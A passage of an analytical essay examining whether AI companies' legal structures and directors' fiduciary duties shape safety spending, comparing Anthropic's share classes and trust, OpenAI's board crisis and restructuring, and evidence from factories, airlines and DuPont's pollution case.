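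The warnings are still unusual. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst accidents. Such warnings help the company legally, because investors who have read that it may put its mission first will find it hard to argue later that it misled them. They might have a better case if the company advertised its caution and then abandoned it.

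Anthropic has already given up business on principle. The US government wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, as Nolan recounts, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court sided largely with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The prospectus warns that other customers may now hesitate to buy. The refusal is hard to reconcile with the idea that boards protect outsiders only when doing so is profitable, though an ordinary company could have refused and cited its reputation. The decision concerned who may use the models and for what, so it is weak evidence about research budgets.

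Anthropic's spending commitments may limit its freedom more than its charter does. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion when it filed. By Vonk's figures, the share offering and a private stock sale added about $105 billion, so cash would cover about 30% of the commitments. Revenue or new investors must supply the rest. If Anthropic slowed down and lost customers, it would still owe the money. Shareholders who can't vote down a delay can still refuse to buy more shares.

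### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

People who bought Anthropic shares in November have almost no say in any of this. The company has five classes of stock, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how they divide control.

The public holds Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote. A company owned by the seven founders holds the single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1% and elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, it follows the Class A vote. The share disappears once the number of founders in the founders' company has stayed below three for 90 days. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with money and computing power, hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

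Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove the majority of the company's board. Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company. When the trust began in 2023, they could choose only one of five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, set out how this number would rise to three. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the prospectus states that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly through the directors they pick.

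Suppose the trust's four directors want to hold a model back for six months and the founders' three don't. The board votes four to three for the delay. Ordinary shareholders can't remove the four, and neither can the founders' 50.1%, because that vote doesn't cover the trust's seats. The founders would need another group on their side. Mowshowitz concludes that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. (Employees have their own Class E shares, which vote only on a few specified matters.)

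The trust's majority also depends on whether it fills its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that in early October one of the trust's four seats was empty and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote. The trust's directors could at best tie the vote three to three, which left the decision with Amodei. The trust's rules weren't public at that point either, so outsiders couldn't tell what it would take to dissolve the trust.

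The trustees also might not push for more safety than the founders would. The four in office at the time of the filing came from global health, national security, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The founders' special share was new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the offering that it was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The founders still have a personal financial interest in the share price. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion each. A delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost each of them $2 billion on paper, including $400 million they plan to keep.

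Once Anthropic's Class F share is gone, the company's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace the whole board in one election.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI has already shown how much a board's legal powers can matter in a crisis. In 2023 the company was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors had a duty to its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. The agreement with investors warned them that the mission came before profit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in.

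On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later they agreed to take him back. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed Altman lost their seats.

The employees made the most effective threat. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Many were loyal to him, and the board never gave them a convincing explanation for firing him. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale.

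Microsoft made the threat credible. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held rights to its technology. Within three days of the dismissal, it had offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, so the staff could have continued much the same work at Microsoft. Other investors pressed for Altman's return, and some reportedly looked into suing, but the board gave in before anyone sued.

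The directors could legally have refused. One of them, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But if they had refused, they would have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while its former employees built the same systems at Microsoft, whose board answered to shareholders.

Fiduciary duty therefore can't explain the reversal, since these directors had no duty to maximise anybody's returns. People with shares, chips and job offers achieved what the duty is supposed to achieve. The reversal is weaker evidence about safety spending, because the board wasn't trying to fund safety or delay a model. OpenAI's later independent review found a breakdown in trust and concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused Altman's dismissal. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board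 inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A board that asked for two more months of testing, and explained why, might well keep its staff, some of whom would welcome the extra time.

If Mowshowitz is right about Anthropic's founders and employees, they could vote to override the company's trust, much as a similar coalition defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to leave. Amazon and Google have no votes, but they could still have influence, as Microsoft did without a seat on OpenAI's board.

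### The terms of OpenAI's reorganisation

Investors later asked for a more conventional company. SoftBank reserved the right to cut its promised investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states.

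The reorganisation followed that October. The operating business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and investors exchanged their capped returns for ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the stock, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the Group's directors.

The attorneys general agreed, on several conditions, not to oppose the change. On matters of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can order precautions or stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't be on the Group's board, and within a year the nonprofit needed at least two directors, including that chair, who weren't on that board.

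These terms go well beyond Delaware's balancing duty. If OpenAI's directors considered the two-month delay as a safety question, they would have to disregard the $5 billion. Public officials agreed to the terms with the company, so enforcement doesn't depend on a shareholder who owns $2 million in stock and cares about humanity.

A company can still get around the terms. Its board could treat the division of computing power between teams as ordinary business rather than a safety question. The terms also set no minimum for safety staff or compute, and a committee that can stop a release can't make a company fund research. The mission is open to interpretation too. OpenAI's chief scientist has argued that the company must stay at the frontier to have any influence, and a director who believes that can vote for speed while considering only humanity's interests.

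OpenAI's nonprofit has its own reason to favor growth, because the money it can give away depends on the value of the shares it holds. Anthropic's trustees don't have that incentive. But OpenAI's nonprofit can choose every director of the operating company, while Anthropic's trust chooses four of seven.

### Founders nobody can outvote

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. It had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing the change, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which Musk controls and whose directors have ordinary duties to shareholders, now develops xAI's model, Grok.

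Alphabet and Meta have had ordinary legal forms throughout, but their outside shareholders can't replace the board. Both companies gave their founders shares with ten votes each, so a founder needs only one-eleventh of the voting stock, about 9%, to match everyone else's votes combined. If Zuckerberg opposes a proposal at Meta, it fails even when every other shareholder supports it. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* groups Anthropic's founders with those of Alphabet and Meta.

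These founders don't have to fear dismissal, which removes one source of pressure on directors at Alphabet and Meta. Shareholders can still sue, but courts give boards wide discretion. Between 2020 and 2024 Meta lost more than $60 billion on its virtual reality division, largely because Zuckerberg believed in it, and unhappy investors couldn't stop him. He presented it as a long-term bet on profit, which the law allows. He could have justified a much larger safety programme in the same way, at a fraction of the cost. If Meta spends little on safety, the most likely reason is that he doesn't want to spend more.

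Google owns DeepMind, so DeepMind's founders couldn't change its legal structure on their own. Its leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent structure, partly so that Google wouldn't have sole control of very powerful AI. The talks ended in 2021 without a change. DeepMind still publishes a great deal of safety research as part of an ordinary company.

### Drift and accountability

Some critics expect the missions in AI companies' charters to give way to profit, which the Harvard Law Review chapter on AI companies calls "amoral drift". OpenAI moved from a pure nonprofit in 2015 to capped returns in 2019 and ordinary shares in 2025, and xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status after about a year. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company drop that status with the approval of a simple majority of its shares, unless its charter requires more, although the board must propose the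 change first. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wonders whether American companies will reconsider their restrictions as less restricted Chinese models become more competitive.

Other critics think these charters leave directors accountable to no one. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that directors who may weigh many people's interests become harder to hold to account, but still have little reason to look after anyone except shareholders and themselves. Outsiders can check whether a company makes a profit, but a board that serves humanity can defend a delay by saying it prevents accidents, or a rushed release by saying it cures diseases sooner. Kreps sees a related danger in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers", where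 people sincerely believe that whatever they are building is good for the world. Vonk argues that at Anthropic, seven founders and five trustees make the decisions, shareholders can't, and only governments are left to oversee them.

The defenders' best reply is that the trust lets somebody other than the shareholders dismiss directors, which the balancing duty does not. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discusses with Tallarita what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit, and the power to choose the board is one plausible answer. Anthropic's special shares also make it much harder to force a sale like Twitter's. The founders' letter and the trust can't guarantee good decisions, but without them an investor who wanted to cut the safety budget could try to elect directors who would.

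Both criticisms seem partly right, each about a different company. OpenAI has drifted towards its investors, though the attorneys general limited how far it went. At Anthropic, control has moved towards the founders. That makes an investor takeover less likely, but it also makes it more likely that nobody could correct the founders if they were wrong.

### Comparing companies by legal form

The two public benefit corporations get the highest safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, but the Institute gives credit for the legal form itself. Its count of safety papers matches legal form less closely, with Google DeepMind between Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta far behind all three. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has the same legal form and kind of founder control as Meta, so legal form can't explain the gap between them.

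Founders' beliefs confound even this much, because founders choose the charter. Suppose one founder would give safety 10% of R&D compute whatever the company's legal form, and another would give it 2%. The first is more likely to set up a public benefit corporation, because it suits what she already wants to do. An observer would then find that public benefit corporations give safety five times the share of compute that other companies do, even if the legal form had no effect. Something like this probably happened with Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over how seriously it took safety.

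Changes of legal form under the same leader are more informative. xAI published no safety papers on the Institute's list, either while it was a public benefit corporation or afterwards. The company was very new in the first period, so this is weak evidence, but the duty to balance clearly didn't produce much that outsiders could see.

OpenAI's history is more direct evidence against the fiduciary argument. Its Superalignment team was short of chips under the nonprofit board, and the company paused training in summer 2026, after it had given investors ordinary shares. The terms set by the attorneys general may have contributed to the pause, but the break-in at Hugging Face would have alarmed any board.

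These cases cannot show whether a charter preserves a commitment after the people who made it are gone. Anthropic's founders may want to spend on safety today even without a trust. The trust's first real test will come when fewer than three founders remain, or earlier if its four directors vote for a delay that the founders and employees oppose.

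## Directors, investors and safety in other industries

The effect of directors' legal duty to shareholders is hard to separate from the effects of other pressures on an AI company's board. Those directors often also own shares, need investors' money and watch rivals. Researchers who studied factories, airlines and a chemical company have come closer to separating these causes.

### Voting as a director and voting as an owner

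Jacob Rose's *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (2007) reports an experiment with 34 directors of Fortune 200 companies, who had served on an average of six boards. Rose randomly assigned half of them to decide as directors of a listed company and the other half as partners in a private firm.

In one case, the company's factory released two toxins. Regulators were about to limit the first, but the second was still legal, although new research suggested it was just as dangerous. Removing the second would reduce profits every year for the foreseeable future, even after allowing for the public's reaction. Of the 17 people voting as partners, 14 chose to remove it, compared with 2 of the 17 voting as directors. In the other case, a gap in federal rules allowed the company to cut down an old-growth forest, and 7 partners but only 1 director voted to keep the trees.

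The toxin result is too large to be a plausible fluke, even with so few people. The forest result is less certain than the paper suggests. Rose reports p < 0.001 for both, but an exact test on the forest votes gives about 0.04.

In interviews afterwards, nearly everyone in the director group cited their legal responsibility. "I cannot violate my responsibility to owners," one said. Most also said the harm upset them. None of the people voting as partners brought up legal liability.

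This is the most direct evidence for the fiduciary argument, but the two roles differ in more than their legal duties. A partner who cuts the toxin gives up her own money, while a director gives up other people's, and many people would hesitate to do that even if no court could hold them liable. The partners may also have wanted to look good. When Rose asked how most other partners would vote, only 8 of the 17 expected them to cut the toxin. By that measure, the gap between partners and directors shrinks from 71 percentage points to 41, which is still large.

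It is less clear that these directors believed in a stricter duty than courts impose. In the case they considered, lawyers, accountants and outside experts all expected the measure to lose money indefinitely. A board that approved it on those facts would have had no business reason to give a court.

The law did not require the directors to treat the forecast as settled. The business judgment rule lets a board doubt its experts, and one participant did. He thought the estimates were probably wrong and that they left out the long-term cost of harming people, and he voted against profit in both cases. He was also the only participant who served as a social responsibility officer. Another participant, a lawyer, thought the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock exchange rules required him to focus even more on shareholders, though those rules mainly concern honest accounts and independent directors.

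AI boards will rarely have such a definite forecast. Nobody can show that a measure against an unprecedented disaster will never benefit the company, so directors who want to pay for it can usually find a business reason. The experiment probably overstates how much the duty would constrain them, as long as their lawyers tell them how much freedom they have.

### The same law, different directors

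Adams, Licht and Sagiv (2011), in *Shareholders and Stakeholders*, surveyed the directors and chief executives of all 288 companies listed in Sweden in 2005. About 35% (628 people) replied. The questions were short, anonymized dilemmas based on famous lawsuits, including those over Henry Ford's plan to benefit his customers and the Chicago Cubs' refusal to play at night.

On average, the directors sided with shareholders over the Cubs' neighbourhood, although the American court had let the club's board do the opposite. Legal scholars told the researchers that Swedish courts would probably decide these cases similarly. The directors therefore favoured shareholders more than a court would have required.

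The law is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Swedish board members with the same legal duties answered differently. Unions appoint some of them, and when shareholders' interests conflicted with employees', the union appointees sided with employees and the other directors with shareholders. Personal values accounted for 21% of the variation in how strongly directors favoured shareholders, and values and union appointment together accounted for 37%. Directors who favoured shareholders more tended to care more about power and achievement and less about equality and everyone's welfare.

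This suggests that choosing different directors can change decisions without changing the law, which is how Anthropic's trust is supposed to work. But even the union appointees sided with shareholders over customers and the neighbourhood, though by a smaller margin. They spoke up mainly for the group they came from, and the possible victims of an AI disaster have no one from their group to represent them.

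Directors of larger and more profitable companies favoured shareholders slightly more. If that held for AI, a company's board would not become more generous to outsiders as the company's position improved. However, the difference disappeared in comparisons of companies within the same industry.

All groups, including the directors who sided with shareholders in the dilemmas, also preferred their company's website to promise consideration for everyone the company affects. An AI company's mission statement may likewise be a poor guide to how its board would vote.

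The main weakness of the survey is that the directors faced no consequences for their answers. It also had no question about what they thought the law required, so it can't distinguish a mistaken belief about their duties from a sincere preference for shareholders.

### Injuries at companies that just meet profit forecasts

Financial analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and managers try hard not to fall short. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found that injury rates at American workplaces were higher when the company met or barely beat the forecast than when it missed it or beat it comfortably. According to OHS Insider, which covers workplace safety, the data ran from 2002 to 2011, and about 1 worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or barely beat the forecast, compared with 1 in 27 at the others. For a company with 10,000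 workers, that would mean about 46 more injuries.

Directors owe the same duty whether their company beats its forecast by a cent or by a dollar, so the duty can't easily explain this difference, but pressure to meet a forecast that investors are watching can. Companies that narrowly met their forecasts had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which includes spending on safety.

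A company has the most reason to cut corners on safety when it is close to its forecast, because it doesn't need to when it is far above and gains little when it is far below. Similarly, an extra month of testing hurts an AI company most when a rival is only weeks ahead or behind.

Caskey and Ozel did not observe safety budgets, and their study cannot prove that the forecasts caused the injuries. A rush of orders, for example, could both help a company meet its forecast and exhaust its workers.

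The link was weaker where unions were more common, where companies did more business with the government, and where injury claims had a larger effect on insurance premiums. Insurers can adjust those premiums because workplace injuries happen every day. They have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price, so premiums would be a much weaker check on that risk.

Investors' attention can also help. Bradley, Mao and Zhang found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, invested more in safety and more often included safety clauses in their chief executives' pay contracts. The two findings are compatible if analysts' questions encourage safety in general while a forecast just within reach encourages managers to cut it. However, analysts can look up how many workers a company injures but not how much computing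 power most AI companies give to safety, so Anthropic's stock market listing may add to the pressure for profit without adding much scrutiny of safety work.

### Debt, cash and airline accidents

A company may also cut safety because it is short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 American companies. Following the same workplaces over time, they found that when a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate the next year was 5.6% higher. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

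Something else could have raised both debt and injuries, such as bad management. The researchers therefore looked at three events that suddenly changed how much cash some companies had:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008, the credit crisis hurt companies whose loans were about to fall due.
- Throughout the period, swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses.

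In all three cases, companies with more cash had fewer injuries. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8% to 12%. None of the tests is conclusive. The oil test covered only 19 oil companies, and in the credit crisis test, injury rates in the two groups were already moving differently before the crisis. Still, the three events affected different companies, so one hidden cause is unlikely to explain all the results.

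These cuts may have hurt shareholders too. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower company value, and Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each extra injury cost a company about $99,000. Suppose a $60,000 machine guard would prevent one injury. Buying it would gain shareholders $39,000, but a company that needs the $60,000 for a loan payment this month may still not buy it. Its board would then be spending less on safety than if it strictly followed its duty to shareholders.

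AI companies could face the same problem even while leading the race. Anthropic, for example, depends on customers and investors to pay for most of the computing power it has promised to buy. Research on a disaster that may never happen is easy to postpone. Cohn and Wardlaw note that serious accidents are rare even in factories, which makes it hard to show investors what preventing them is worth.

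Airlines offer the closest parallel to safety that varies with a company's standing. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1990 study by Nancy Rose and a 1997 study by Georges Dionne and colleagues that both found serious accidents were less likely at airlines with higher operating margins. In the 1997 study, debt seemed to matter only for airlines that owed more than they owned. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite studies finding that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and that trucking companies with higher market values had fewer violations in roadside inspections.

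The airline results count against the last step of the fiduciary argument. Directors have the same duties whatever their airline's profit margin, yet more profitable airlines had better safety records. However, these results are correlations, and they measure accidents rather than safety spending. A struggling airline might have more accidents because its planes are older, or a crash might have driven away passengers and caused the low profits.

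An AI company's financial strength is also different from its position in the race. The company with the best model can still lose money, and a profitable company such as Alphabet can easily afford more safety work even when its models are less capable. If AI resembled the airline industry, safety spending would follow profits or cash more closely than model rankings.

Airlines also have much stronger reasons than AI companies to prevent accidents. A crash kills their own customers and crew and destroys an expensive aircraft, and airlines can learn from minor incidents that something is wrong. An AI company could cut its research on catastrophic risks for years without any visible effect. The airline evidence is therefore a better guide to the ordinary reliability of AI products than to work that protects outsiders from rare disasters.

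### The price of DuPont's pollution

The best-documented comparison for harm to outsiders is a DuPont chemical plant in West Virginia. DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, and from 1951 to 2013 it released PFOA into the surrounding air, ground and water. By 1984, people inside the company knew PFOA was toxic and built up in human blood. That year they learned it had reached the local drinking water. Executives met to choose between stopping, adding equipment to reduce the pollution, and continuing as before. They continued as before and more than doubled production.

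Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents from later lawsuits to reconstruct what each choice was worth at the time.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of people nearby | at least $369 million |
| Legal penalties the company later paid | about $100 million |
| Incinerator to reduce the pollution | $18.8 million |

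The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The estimate of health costs covers only six diseases among 70,000 people and leaves out all environmental damage. Even so, the estimate is about 20 times the cost of the incinerator, so the incinerator was clearly worth building for society.

Whether spending $18.8 million to avoid a later penalty made sense for DuPont's shareholders depended on the chance of getting caught. DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion, mostly in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales reduce this to its 1984 value, about $100 million, using the interest rate of the time, 9.8%, because money set aside in 1984 would have grown for decades before the company had to pay. At that value, the spending was worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay was above 19%. If DuPont had expected to pay the full $1.1 billion immediately, a chance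 of 2% would have been enough.

Shapira and Zingales think the chance of DuPont being caught looked lower than 19% in 1984, because the victims were later lucky several times. They found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and he obtained unusually frank emails. A new legal rule in West Virginia let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill, and the victims' lawyers used settlement money to pay for a huge health study. If four independent events each had a 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time. This illustration is too favourable to their case, because it leaves out every other way DuPont could have been caught.

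The 19% figure also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. If the company had expected that damage to cost it another $100 million, the threshold would have fallen to about 9%. The documents don't show that executives made any such calculation, but they do show that executives were unsure how bad the harm was and chose not to find out. In 1991, when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

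The case supports the narrower version of the fiduciary argument, in which a company neglects measures that protect only outsiders. It doesn't show that the law required this neglect. A court would have been very unlikely to punish directors for spending $1 million a year to reduce the legal risks of a business that earned at least $100 million a year. Most of the directors were also in a bonus plan tied to the company's earnings, which gave them a personal reason to put profit first.

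DuPont's advantage from delay may not carry over to AI. If a model causes a disaster within two years of its release, discounting for the delay barely reduces the penalty's present value. But if the disaster were very large, limited liability would protect the owners, who would still bear only a small part of the harm.

The secrecy applies more directly to AI companies. DuPont knew far more about PFOA than regulators or neighbours did, and an AI company knows far more than outsiders about the models it keeps internal. It also decides how hard to look for dangers in them. Shapira and Zingales argue that larger fines alone could make companies hide more. They propose rewarding insiders who expose pollution and strengthening directors' duty to watch for problems, which is the duty Boeing's shareholders invoked.

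One company's history can show that pollution is sometimes profitable, but not how often. DuPont was also not racing to release Teflon, so the case provides no evidence on whether a lead would have made it more careful.

### What a shareholder vote can show

Investors sometimes push for more safety, as McRitchie's lawsuit against Meta's directors showed. Shareholders have also put proposals about AI to a vote at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, typically asking for a report or closer oversight by the board. These votes are usually advisory. American rules also let companies leave out proposals about their ordinary business, so a proposal to give safety 10% of R&D compute might never reach the ballot.

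At Meta and Alphabet, the results can understate other shareholders' support for a proposal because the founders hold so many votes. Suppose a request for a report on AI risks received 15% of the vote at each of the four companies, with the founders of Meta and Alphabet voting against it. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, about 38% of the remaining votes would have supported the request. At Alphabet, where the two founders hold just over half, the figure would be about 31%. Microsoft and Amazon have no shares with extra votes, so the 15% would be much closer to what investors as a whole wanted.

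Even a high vote for a report would be weak evidence of how much profit investors would give up, because a report costs them almost nothing. A proposal to delay the next model by two months, with an estimate of the lost revenue, would be a much better test.
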